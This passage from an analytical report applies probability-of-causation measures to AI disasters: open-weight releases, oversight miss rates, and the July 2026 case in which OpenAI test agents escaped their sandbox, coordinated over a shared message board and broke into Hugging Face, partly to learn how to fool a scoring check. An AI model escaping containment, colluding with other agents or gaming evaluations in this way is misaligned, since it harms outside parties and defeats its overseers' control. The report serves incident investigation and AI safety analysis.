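If the release multiplies the monthly risk by k and has a lead of L months, then for small risks FAR over T months is about (L/T) × (1 − 1/k), as long as T is at least L.

| Lead over the next similar release | FAR within the lead | FAR over one year | FAR over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 4 months | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 7 months | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
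| 2 years | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

With a four-month lead, the release adds about 0.4 percentage points of risk over either period, so a FAR of 0.08 does not mean that the release did less harm than the 0.50 suggests. FAR is lower over the longer period because that period includes many possible disasters that the release did not affect.

After a disaster, which of these figures applies depends largely on the date. If it happens in month three, PN is 0.50. If it happens in month ten, PN is close to 0, as long as the risk in any month depends only on the models available in that month. But attacks take time to prepare, and preparation for one in month ten may have begun in month two. Investigators should ask when the attackers got hold of the model and whether they could have started as early with another model.

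There are now reasonable estimates of how long such leads are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared open and closed models on an index built from many tests. For each day from January to late May 2026, it found the last date on which no model was significantly better than that day's best open model. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model must have the higher score. Epoch AI thinks the true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies sometimes hold back their strongest closed models. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. Earlier in the year, AISI had found a lag of four to seven months.

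These lags are a fair guide to the lead only if the company that publishes its weights is at the closed frontier. A company that is one of several publishing open models has a much shorter lead. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out on 27 January 2026 with a score of 148.2, and Z.ai's GLM-5 followed on 11 February with 146.6, with widely overlapping margins of error. If the two models were equally useful to an attacker, Moonshot could reasonably argue that its release brought the capability forward by only about two weeks.

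The claim is harder for a frontier company to support. The company must show that someone else was going to publish weights, because a competitor could reach the same level and keep its weights private. The competitor's actual release date can also mislead. If the competitor built on the published weights, or published only to keep up, it would have published later without the first release, so the lead was longer than the gap between the two release dates.

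A delay can also reduce the later risk if defenders use the time. If they fix enough flaws in the four months to lower the monthly risk afterwards from 0.2% to 0.15%, the two-year risk without the early release is 3.35%, and FAR rises from 0.08 to 0.29. Z.ai appears to have had this in mind with GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, it first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. AISI found that open models were catching up faster than before. It warned that this leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

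### Defensive uses and the lack of a way back

Open models also help defenders, which is one reason to doubt monotonicity here. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the AI risk group SaferAI, calls this overstated because ransomware gangs can change tactics within a week, faster than hospitals can.

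The credit the release deserves again depends on the baseline. If the alternative is offering the same model through an interface, the release gets credit only for defensive work that needed the weights. Tse and colleagues mention some, such as running a model on one's own computers during an incident without depending on a few closed providers. Defenders can often find flaws in their own code through an interface too.

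The balance between attackers and defenders has also shifted since 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of automated flaw-finding as low. They assumed that defenders would still have better access to the best tools and would use them. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for six releases at about $1,000 each. The defenders had already repaired the flaws, but publishing the repairs gave attackers an opening. Researchers did this, not criminals, and a closed model might have managed it too, though its provider could at least try to detect such requests.

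It could also withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two of OpenAI's releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month.

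This can matter even if a model is just as dangerous behind an interface. Suppose the model raises the monthly risk from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the company discovers the danger after one month. If the model is behind an interface, the company withdraws it and the risk returns to 0.1%, but if the weights are public, the risk stays at 0.2%. The risk over two years is then 2.5% with the interface and 4.7% with public weights, so the FAR of publishing the weights is 0.47, even though publication made no difference in the first month.

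If another developer would have published a similar model after four months, that FAR drops to 0.06, because withdrawing the first model would have lowered the risk for only three months. Nobody could undo the other developer's release either. A limit on how capable open models may become therefore has to take effect before any developer releases a model that exceeds it.

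## How far weak oversight would be the cause

Keeping a model's weights private helps only if somebody monitors the model and intervenes when it does something dangerous. Oversight here means any check of that kind, such as a program that reads an agent's output or a person who must approve its commands. Every check misses some dangerous actions, and the share it misses largely determines how far weak oversight would be the cause of a disaster.

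### The miss rate

Let a be the chance that an AI system attempts a dangerous action, and let the miss rate m be the share of such actions that oversight fails to stop. If every missed action leads to disaster, the risk of disaster is a × m. With m1 for the miss rate of weak oversight and m0 for that of strong oversight, the probability of necessity (PN) is

PN = 1 − (a × m0)/(a × m1) = 1 − m0/m1.

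If weak oversight misses 50% of dangerous actions and strong oversight misses 10%, PN is 0.8, whatever a is. The probability of sufficiency (PS) does depend on a. If a is 2%, the risks are 1% and 0.2%, and

PS = (0.01 − 0.002)/(1 − 0.002) = 0.008.

This helps an inquiry, because miss rates are much easier to measure than the chance that an AI system attempts something dangerous. Testers can plant dangerous actions among harmless ones and count how many the overseers miss. The measured miss rate will be too low if real dangerous actions are harder to spot than planted ones.

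The formula assumes that strong oversight stops everything weak oversight would stop. If it doesn't, 0.8 is only a lower limit. The chance a cancels out because the formula compares the same system under weak and strong oversight. It would not cancel if the formula compared two different systems, since developers may put strong oversight where the danger is greatest.

Oversight can also change a. If strong oversight deters half of all attempts, a falls from 2% to 1%, p0 falls to 0.1% and PN rises to 0.9. But a developer that trusts its strong oversight may deploy a more reckless system. If that raised a to 6%, p0 would be 0.6% and PN would be only 0.4.

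### Repeated attempts

An AI agent may attempt something dangerous many times, and thousands of copies may run at once. Suppose a system attempts ten dangerous actions, any one of which is enough for a disaster. Weak oversight stops each action with probability 0.5 and strong oversight with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The disaster then happens unless oversight stops all ten. The risk is 1 − 0.5^10 = 99.9% under weak oversight and 1 − 0.9^10 = 65% under strong oversight, so PN is only 0.35. Strong oversight would probably have failed too, even though it stops any single action 90% of the time.

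The probability of necessity (PN) is 0.12 with twenty attempts and 0.005 with fifty. For weak oversight to have a PN of at least 0.5 after 1,000 attempts, the strong oversight it is compared with could miss at most about one action in 1,400.

The assumption that the attempts are independent is questionable, because a monitor that misses one kind of attack will probably miss it again. If all ten attempts are of the same kind, and each form of oversight either always or never detects that kind, the risk is 50% under weak oversight and 10% under strong oversight, and PN is again 0.8.

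The response to a detected attempt matters as well. If the overseers shut the system down the first time they catch it, only the first attempt counts, because it either succeeds or ends the run. An attack may also consist of ten steps that must all go undetected. The table assumes that the system attempts the dangerous actions, so a is 1.

| Dangerous actions | Risk under weak oversight | Risk under strong oversight | PN | PS |
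|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Ten attempts, no shutdown after a catch | 99.9% | 65% | 0.35 | 0.997 |
| Ten attempts, shutdown after the first catch | 50% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Ten steps of one attack, all of which must escape notice | 0.1% | almost 0% | almost 1 | 0.001 |

The second and third rows also give a PN for failing to shut the system down. With a miss rate of 10%, the risk is 65% if the system keeps running after a catch and 10% if it is shut down, so PN is 1 − 10/65 = 0.85. An overseer that catches 90% of dangerous actions can still be the probable cause of a disaster if it lets the system keep running.

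### Oversight in degrees

Oversight comes in many degrees, not only the weak and strong levels considered so far, and PN depends on which stronger level is the baseline. The actual miss rate here is always 50%.

| Miss rate of the oversight used for comparison | PN, one attempt | PN, ten independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.99 |

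Even a careful company can have a high PN, because PN measures how much better oversight would have helped, not how bad the actual oversight was. If a company's oversight misses 1% of dangerous actions and the baseline misses 0.1%, PN for a single attempt is 0.9. If the company's oversight misses 50% and the baseline misses 10%, PN is lower, at 0.8.

*Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (Li and Pearl, 2022) extends the probabilities of causation to factors and outcomes with more than two values. In its general form of PN, an investigator chooses another level of the factor and another outcome. PN is then the probability that this other outcome would have occurred at that other level, given the actual level and outcome. The paper also derives bounds on PN from combined trial and observational data.

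These limits can be wider when there are more than two levels of oversight. Suppose 1,000 AI deployments each attempt one dangerous action. There are 250 incidents among 500 deployments with weak oversight, 90 among 300 with moderate oversight and 20 among 200 with strong oversight. A trial shows that there would be 100 incidents if all 1,000 had strong oversight. Of these, 20 would be among the deployments that already have strong oversight and 80 among the other 800.

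In the worst case for strong oversight, all 80 incidents would occur in the 250 deployments that had an incident under weak oversight. Strong oversight would then have prevented the other 170 incidents, so PN is at least 170/250 = 0.68. If the 500 deployments without weak oversight all had strong oversight instead, the lower limit would be 0.80. The upper limit is 1 in both cases. The third level widens the range because the data don't show how many of the 80 incidents belong to the deployments with moderate oversight.

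### Absent safeguards and norms

Suppose an AI agent brings down a power grid on a night when the developer's monitoring team has gone home. The team could have stopped it, but so could a technician who happened to unplug the data centre, a rival company that offered to monitor the agent, or a parliament that had banned such agents. Nobody did any of these things, and each omission has a PN close to 1. There are endless other omissions like these, and PN gives no reason to pick one over another as the cause.

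Most people would name the monitoring team and ignore the rival company. The usual explanation is that a law, a promise by the developer or industry custom created an expectation that the team would be there, and people treat an omission as a cause when it breaks such a norm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) cites experimental evidence for the influence of norms. People generally judge the event closest to an outcome to be the most causal, but in a 2014 study by Reuter and colleagues, this preference almost disappeared when the earlier person had broken a norm and the later one had not.

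A broken norm does not guarantee a high PN. If a developer skipped a compulsory test that could never have revealed the flaw, it broke the rule, but the omission made no difference to the disaster. An inquiry can therefore use norms to choose which omissions to examine, then use PN to measure how much each one mattered. This answers the objection that the inquiry is circular because it uses ideas about blame to find causes, and looks for causes in order to decide whom to blame.

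A norm also helps in choosing which level of oversight to compare against. If regulations require a miss rate of no more than 10%, then 10% is the natural baseline for a company whose oversight missed 50%. New technology may have no settled norm, and people tend to raise their standards after a disaster. An inquiry into blame should use the standard that applied at the time. To recommend better rules, it can also calculate PN for stricter standards, as long as it reports those results separately.

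### How people assign causality to users, AI systems and developers

Carro and Lagnado tested how people make these judgements when an AI system is involved. In five online studies, they gave British and American participants invented stories in which somebody hacks into bank accounts and people lose money. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far each party caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the loss. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without that party's contribution. Subtracting this last rating from 100 gives a rough estimate of the PN participants had in mind.

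In the first study, which had 50 participants, a user asked an AI system to make money, and the system chose to do so by hacking. The second study, with 159 participants, varied who chose the goal and who chose the means. The table gives average ratings from the second study.

| Story | Causality, user | Causality, AI | Loss without user | Loss without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hacking | 82 | 62 | 24 | 22 |
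| The user asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 41 | 19 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 48 | 29 |

In the first row, the implied PN is about 0.76 for the user and 0.78 for the AI, a difference that is not statistically significant. Yet participants rated the user 20 points more causal and 39 points more to blame than the AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people saw the AI as lacking autonomy because it merely carried out an order. In the other two stories, the party with the higher causality rating also had the higher implied PN, so necessity may be part of what people judge, though it clearly isn't all of it.

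In the third study, with 160 participants, the human and the AI swapped roles. When an AI ordered a human to hack the accounts, participants rated the human's causality at about 83 and the AI's at about 57. Their ratings of how likely the loss would have been without the human and without the AI again did not differ significantly. People therefore assigned more causality to the human whether the human gave the order or carried it out.

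The fourth study, also with 160 participants, added the AI's developer and is the most relevant to oversight. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the other, the developer never ran the tests. Participants gave the developer causality ratings of 78 for ignoring the results and 82 for omitting the tests, a difference that was not significant. In the version without tests, they gave the AI, which itself chose to do the hacking, a rating of 73. They therefore judged an omission long before the hacking to be about as causal as the hacking.

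This is weak evidence for the view that norms determine which omissions people count as causes. Everyone in the stories who omitted a safeguard was expected to provide it, so the study could not show whether an omission would get a lower rating without that expectation. People may also give developers high ratings because they expect them to know the risks.

Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings, and in the fifth study describing the AI in more detail had a similar effect. When the story divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, the causality rating for a user who had only asked for money fell from 51 to 25. PN doesn't fall in this way, because describing a system as two parts doesn't change the chance of a loss without the user. The two ratings are only roughly comparable, because the studies had separate samples and participants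 in the fifth were on average about eight years older than those in the second.

Readers of an inquiry's report will probably judge similarly. A company named alongside several others may look less responsible than it would alone, even if its PN is the same. That is a good reason to state PN separately for each party.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when some of its agents broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had removed some safeguards to measure what the models could do. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

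OpenAI and outside investigators both published accounts in August. OpenAI's technical report covers the company's systems, training and response. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what the agents did and why. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its team, which included a researcher from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's account. The scope of METR's investigation did not include the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

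Both accounts describe a chain of conditions. Many of the tasks were impossible, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but a shared service let them leave messages for each other. According to METR, about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles, and OpenAI had trained its research model to be unusually persistent. The agents also benefited from previously unknown flaws in outside software, login details that other people had exposed online, and weaknesses at Hugging Face.

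Several warnings came before the intrusion. In May an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed the tests on 7 July, when the managers in charge of incident response didn't yet understand the significance of the message board. Within a day, agents had found another way out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as OpenAI missing some warning signs and failing to act on others.

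OpenAI had caught earlier misbehaviour but kept running the tests, or soon restarted them, so weak detection was only part of the problem. This resembles the case of ten attempts in which getting caught does not lead to a shutdown.

The table lists the main conditions and a baseline for each. The PN estimates are rough judgements based on the two accounts, and neither OpenAI nor METR calculates such figures.

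| Condition | Baseline | PN for the July intrusion | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests resumed on 7 July | A pause until staff understood the message board | Close to 1 | Plans for a later restart, to show how long the delay would have been |
| Agents could contact each other | Real isolation | Probably high | Re-runs with isolated agents |
| Impossible tasks | The same test without them | Could be low or high | How often agents with solvable tasks start an intrusion |
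| Research set-up without the usual safety instructions | The set-up customers use | Could be low or high | The rate of break-outs per run with each set-up |
| No monitoring of agents' reasoning during tests | Monitoring linked to on-call staff | High if staff would have stopped the tests | Re-runs with a monitor built before the incident, and drills for staff |
| Training that rewarded workarounds | Training without those rewards | Plausibly high, but unmeasured | A retrained model in the same test |
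| The weakness that agents exploited in June | The same weakness repaired | Close to 0 | Already known, since OpenAI had blocked it before the intrusion |

The decision to resume has a PN close to 1 because the agents that attacked Hugging Face all came from runs that started on or after 7 July. If OpenAI had had no reason to wait, that high PN would be as uninformative as the PN of oxygen in a house fire. The warnings gave OpenAI a reason to wait, which makes the decision a more serious candidate for the cause. But a pause might only have postponed an intrusion unless OpenAI had used the time to isolate its agents properly.

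METR's account also includes an omission for which nobody would be blamed. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce correct answers for any task. They held back from submitting these answers because they believed the scoring system would check how they had got them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this check. But METR understands that OpenAI was not running any such check. If somebody had told the agents so, they might have submitted their answers and finished before the attack. Not telling them may have a high PN, but no norm requires a tester to tell models that cheating will work.

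### Why a large effect on each agent may not settle the case

Repeated attempts make it hard to infer the PN of the whole incident from the behaviour of single agents. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. If the difference arose because the tasks were unsolvable, the fraction of attributable risk (FAR) for a task being discussed is about 0.98.

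FAR for the intrusion could be much lower. Suppose that 84 of the 1,200 agents (7%) would still have found the board without the impossible tasks, and that each agent on the board had the same independent chance of starting the intrusion. If that chance was 0.1%, the risk of an intrusion falls from 70% with 1,200 agents to 8% with 84, so PN is 0.88. If it was 1%, the risk falls from almost 100% to 57%, so PN is 0.43.

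The same problem affects OpenAI's most striking result. After the incident, the company built a new test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, giving the model the instructions and software set-up of OpenAI's coding product, Codex, could cut the rate to less than 1% of its previous level. For a single run, that is a FAR of at least 0.99. But METR reports that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of runs, and OpenAI's report doesn't give the underlying rates. The next table shows the effect of a hundredfold reduction over 10,000 independent runs if one break-out is enough for an intrusion.

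| Rate per run, research set-up | Rate per run, Codex set-up | Risk with research set-up | Risk with Codex set-up | PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0001% | 63% | 1% | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 0.001% | almost 100% | 10% | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.01% | almost 100% | 63% | 0.37 |
| 10% | 0.1% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 0 |

The runs were not really independent, because agents shared what they found. If the intrusion needed many agents to work together, cutting their number a hundredfold would have reduced the risk by more than the table shows. METR believes the agents achieved some things together that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone, but says more experiments would be needed to tell how hard those things were.

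### What re-runs could still show

OpenAI also applied an automatic reviewer, which customers can already use, to the records of some runs and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion at Hugging Face.

An alert helps only if somebody acts on it. If the monitor was certain to raise an alert and staff had a 50% chance of stopping the tests in time, PN for the lack of monitoring would be 0.5. The response on 27 June suggests that staff's chance of stopping them in time was well below 100%. OpenAI has since told staff to pause a run if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a serious alert. PN for the lack of both monitoring and this rule would be higher than PN for the lack of monitoring alone.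 OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so a monitor built in June might have missed more.

Neither account includes a re-run of the incident with a single condition changed. OpenAI's experiment with the Codex set-up comes closest, but it changed the instructions and the software together, so it can't show which mattered. Applying a reviewer to old records shows what it would have flagged, but not whether the agents would have given up or tried something else after being blocked.

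Re-running the whole incident would require tens of thousands of agents and a convincing imitation of Hugging Face. Investigators could more easily restart individual agents just before they found the message board and change one condition, such as giving them a solvable task or removing the board. Restarting the agents later, just before they joined the attack, would test whether a reminder about the limits of the task could still have stopped them. Each experiment would give a PN for one agent's participation. To get a PN for the intrusion, investigators would also need a model of how the agents worked together.

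METR also wants investigations of such incidents to look for causes in training. According to The Decoder, it would ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably address the causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

The main obstacle for the Hugging Face intrusion is access to the research model. METR could not run it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Unless OpenAI makes it available again, experiments have to use other models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack.

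## Several causes of one disaster

Several of the conditions behind the intrusion at Hugging Face may each have had a probability of necessity (PN) close to 1. This is possible because the PNs of different factors do not have to add up to 1. A disaster that needed two factors counts in full towards the PN of each, so the two PNs can total more than 1. If either factor would have been enough without the other, the disaster counts towards neither PN, and an inquiry that calculates each PN separately may seem to have found no cause.

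### Disasters that needed both factors

Suppose the risk of a disaster is 1% with strong oversight and no open-weights release, 2% with the release alone, 3% with weak oversight alone and 10% with both. Both factors were present and the disaster happened. To find the PN of the release, we remove it and leave oversight weak, which gives a risk of 3%. To find the PN of weak oversight, we strengthen oversight and leave the release in place, which gives 2%. If we remove both, the risk is 1%. As long as there is no confounding and neither factor ever prevents a disaster,

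PN of the release = 1 − 3/10 = 0.7

PN of weak oversight = 1 − 2/10 = 0.8

PN of the two together = 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

The separate PNs add up to 1.5, although removing both factors would have averted only 90% of such disasters.

The response types explain the excess. With two factors, each world has four potential outcomes, so there are 16 possible types. Only six remain if neither factor ever prevents a disaster. The four risks do not determine how common each type is, so the table shows the two extremes they allow.

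| Response type | Worlds out of 100, one extreme | Worlds out of 100, other extreme | Which factor was necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster in any case | 1 | 1 | neither |
| Disaster whenever the release happens | 1 | 0 | the release |
| Disaster whenever oversight is weak | 2 | 1 | weak oversight |
| Disaster only with both | 6 | 7 | each of them |
| Disaster with either one | 0 | 1 | neither |
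| Never a disaster | 90 | 90 | no disaster |

At the first extreme, the release was necessary in 1 + 6 = 7 of the 10 disasters and weak oversight in 2 + 6 = 8. Both counts include the 6 disasters that needed both factors. Counting those 6 only once gives 7 + 8 − 6 = 9 of the 10 disasters, which matches the PN of 0.9 for the pair.

Let p₁₁ be the risk with both factors, p₁₀ the risk with the release alone, p₀₁ the risk with weak oversight alone and p₀₀ the risk with neither. The two PNs together exceed the PN of the pair by

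(p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀)/p₁₁ = (10 − 2 − 3 + 1)/10 = 0.6.

The sum of the two factors' PNs minus the PN of the pair equals the share of disasters that needed both factors minus the share for which either would have been enough. This difference is zero if the effects of the two factors on the risk simply add up. In the example, the release alone adds 1 percentage point to a baseline risk of 1%, and weak oversight alone adds 2, so the risk with both would then be 4%. The PNs would be 0.25 for the release and 0.50 for weak oversight, and the PN of the pair would be their sum, 0.75.

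Planners can make the same mistake in reverse. Suppose the original risk is 10%, and one programme persuades the company not to publish the weights while another strengthens the company's oversight. The first programme alone would lower the risk by 7 percentage points and the second alone by 8. A government that added the two evaluations would credit the programmes with removing 15 points, more than the entire original risk, when together they remove 9.

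### Disasters with a spare cause

Suppose two companies publish equally dangerous models. Either release alone raises the risk of disaster from 0 to 10%, and both together raise it no further. PN is then 1 − 10/10 = 0 for each release, but 1 − 0/10 = 1 for the two together. As with the two shots in Pearl's firing squad, each release is unnecessary only because the other also happened.

| How the factors combine | Neither | First alone | Second alone | Both | PN of the first | PN of the second | PN of the pair |
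|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add up | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Effects reinforce each other | 1% | 2% | 3% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Either factor is enough | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Checking pairs of causes is not enough when more than two could each have produced the disaster alone. With five equivalent releases, even a set of four has a PN of 0, because the fifth would have been enough. An inquiry can sensibly start with the whole group and then look for smaller sets that still have a high PN. The seven conditions listed for the Hugging Face intrusion form 127 possible sets, so investigators would have to choose which to examine.

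A set can have a high PN even if some of its members are irrelevant. If the release has a PN of 0.7, then the release together with the colour of the company's logo also has a PN of 0.7. Investigators should therefore drop any member whose removal from the set leaves the PN unchanged. They should also ask whether anybody could have removed the whole set. A regulator might have stopped both companies from publishing, so the set's PN of 1 is relevant to the regulator's failure to act. Neither company could have stopped the other, so each release's PN of 0 correctly measures what the company could have prevented by acting alone.

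### When one cause acts before the other

Philosophers call it pre-emption when one cause produces an outcome before a backup cause can. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe an autonomous military drone that must decide whether to bomb a camp. There are two camps close together, one of refugees and one of rebels who are about to attack the refugees and kill them all. The drone bombs the refugees by mistake. The bombing killed them, but it has a PN of 0 for their deaths because the rebels would have killed them anyway.

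Pre-emption produces the same pattern of risks as the two releases. The refugees die if the drone bombs them, if the rebels attack or if both happen, and they live if neither does. Even exact measurements of these four risks would not show whether two causes acted together or one acted before the other could. To tell the difference, we have to know what happened between the cause and the deaths. Tian and Pearl admit that PN and PS are "too crude" for cases with several stages, and say that the definition of a cause has to include the structure of the process in between.

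Defining the event more narrowly, as the refugees' deaths at noon rather than their deaths that day, does not solve the problem with PN. It gives the bombing a PN of 1, because the rebels would have come later. But a headwind that delayed the drone by a minute also has a PN of 1 for deaths at exactly that time, and nobody would call the headwind a cause of the refugees' deaths.

An AI inquiry could easily meet such a case. Suppose criminals use one company's published model to shut down a power grid, and they have another company's equivalent model on their disks. Both releases have a PN of 0. Server records might show which model they used, and most people would want the inquiry's answer to reflect that.

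### Actual causation

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined "actual cause" for this purpose. An actual cause is an event that brought about the outcome in a particular case, even if something else would have done so otherwise. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) uses the same kind of causal model as PN, but tests a factor while holding some other facts fixed. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the simplest version of the test. An event is an actual cause if it and the outcome both happened, if the outcome would not have happened without the event when some set of other facts is held as it actually was, and if no part of the cause is superfluous. The last condition prevents "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" from counting as the cause of a fire.

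To apply this to the drone, we need a model that includes the intermediate steps:

- The bombs kill the refugees if the drone drops them on the camp.
- The rebels kill the refugees if they attack and the bombs have not already killed them.
- The refugees die if either the bombs or the rebels kill them.

If we remove only the bombing, the second line takes effect and the rebels kill the refugees. But in fact the rebels killed nobody. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the bombing, the refugees live. The bombing is therefore an actual cause.

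The rebels' plan fails the same test, so it is not a cause. If we remove the plan, the bombs still kill the refugees, whichever actual facts we hold fixed.

The test uses a strange situation, in which the rebels attack defenceless people and kill none of them, only to isolate the path by which the bombing led to the deaths. It does not predict what would have happened without the bombing. Finding that an event was an actual cause therefore does not show how many lives would have been saved without it. In the power grid example, the release that the criminals used is an actual cause of the blackout, but the blackout would still have happened if only that release had been prevented.

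Halpern's test gives a different answer for causes that act together. In his example, lightning strikes, an arsonist drops a match, and a forest burns. If either would have been enough, the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is only "part of a cause". This agrees with a PN of 0 for each and 1 for the pair. If the fire needed both, each is a cause in its own right. Earlier versions of the definition count the lightning and the match as separate causes in both situations, so a list of causes would not show whether the fire needed both.

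The definition has had three versions since 2001, largely because critics kept finding cases in which it gave the wrong answer. In one case, A loads B's gun but B never fires, and C shoots a prisoner with another gun. Under the original definition, A loading the gun was a cause of the death. An inquiry that applied this definition could blame the release of a model that the attackers never used. Both later versions avoid this error. Halpern says he knows no way to prove any definition right, and he judges them by how well they handle examples.

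The answer also depends on the causal model. In the drone example, a model without the two intermediate steps would treat the bombing and the rebels' plan alike. Halpern also shows that if the model of the forest fire records whether one source or both started it, the lightning and the match each become full causes. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) concludes that judgements of actual causation are subjective in this sense. Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence as an advantage, because people then argue about which model represents the events better, as lawyers already do. That seems reasonable when people disagree about facts, such as which AI model the attackers ran, but it is less reassuring when two experts agree on the facts and have merely chosen different levels of detail.

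### Degrees of responsibility

Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, an event either is a cause or is not. In 2004 Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility for each factor, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* gives as 1/(k + 1). Here k is the number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor. If two equivalent releases both contributed to a disaster, one would have to be removed before the other mattered, so k is 1 and each has a degree of 1/2. With five equivalent releases, each has a degree of 1/5. If a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2, seven of the 17 would have to switch sides before one more switch changed the result, so each of the 17 votes has a degree of 1/8.

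These degrees are not shares either, because they can add up to more than 1. If a disaster needed both the release and weak oversight, k is 0 for each, and each has a degree of 1. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) defines a degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what an agent knows. For an inquiry that knew only the four risks in the first example, the expected degree would be between 0.70 and 0.75 for the release and between 0.80 and 0.85 for weak oversight. The lower figures are the two PNs, and the higher ones add half the probability of the case in which either factor alone would have been enough.

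*A Computationally Feasible Framework* proposes another graded measure, probabilistic causal impact. The paper's example of the problem is a bank that rejects all women and checks only men's credit scores. The bank rejects Alice, who also has bad credit. If she had been a man with the same credit, the bank would have checked it and rejected her anyway. Better credit alone would not have got her the loan either, because she would still have been a woman. Her sex was the actual cause, because the bank never checked her credit.

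Finding an actual cause can require searching every possible set of facts to hold fixed, and the number of sets grows exponentially with the size of the model. Probabilistic causal impact replaces the search with an average. The analyst weights the sets, samples them according to those weights, and measures how often changing the factor would change the outcome and how often keeping it would preserve the outcome. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the resulting score is positive exactly when the factor is an actual cause. In Alice's case, the method correctly ranks sex above credit, but the order reverses if no facts are held fixed.

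Averaging can also give a lower score to a cause that had its effect only by a fluke. Suppose somebody drops a match far from a petrol station, and it sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the pumps and sets the station on fire. Dropping the match was an actual cause of the station fire, just as it would have been beside the pumps. But an analyst who gives little weight to freak circumstances will score it lower than dropping a match beside the pumps.

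However, the analyst has to choose the weights, and sampling can miss a dependence that appears only in a few rare sets. The method also requires a fitted causal model that can simulate what would have happened under each change. Investigators might be able to build one for a group of AI agents in a test environment. For a disaster that involves criminals, companies and governments, they would have to guess most of the model, and the score would depend on those guesses.

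### Dividing responsibility between two factors

A court or an insurer may need shares of responsibility that add up to 100%. Luo and colleagues propose a way to calculate them for two factors. They first divide responsibility within each of the six response types. If only one factor made a difference, it gets all the responsibility. If the disaster needed both, or either would have been enough, each gets half. If the disaster would have happened without either, the responsibility goes to the background. They then average the shares across the types, weighting each type by its probability given that the disaster occurred.

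At the first extreme in the table of six types, the release gets the 1 world in which it alone mattered and half of the 6 that needed both, which makes 4 of the 10 disasters. Weak oversight gets 2 + 3 = 5, and the background gets 1. At the other extreme, the release gets half of 7 and half of 1, which again makes 4, and weak oversight again gets 5. The shares are 40%, 50% and 10% whichever mixture of types is the true one, so the four risks are enough to calculate them. In general, if there is no confounding and neither factor ever prevents the disaster,

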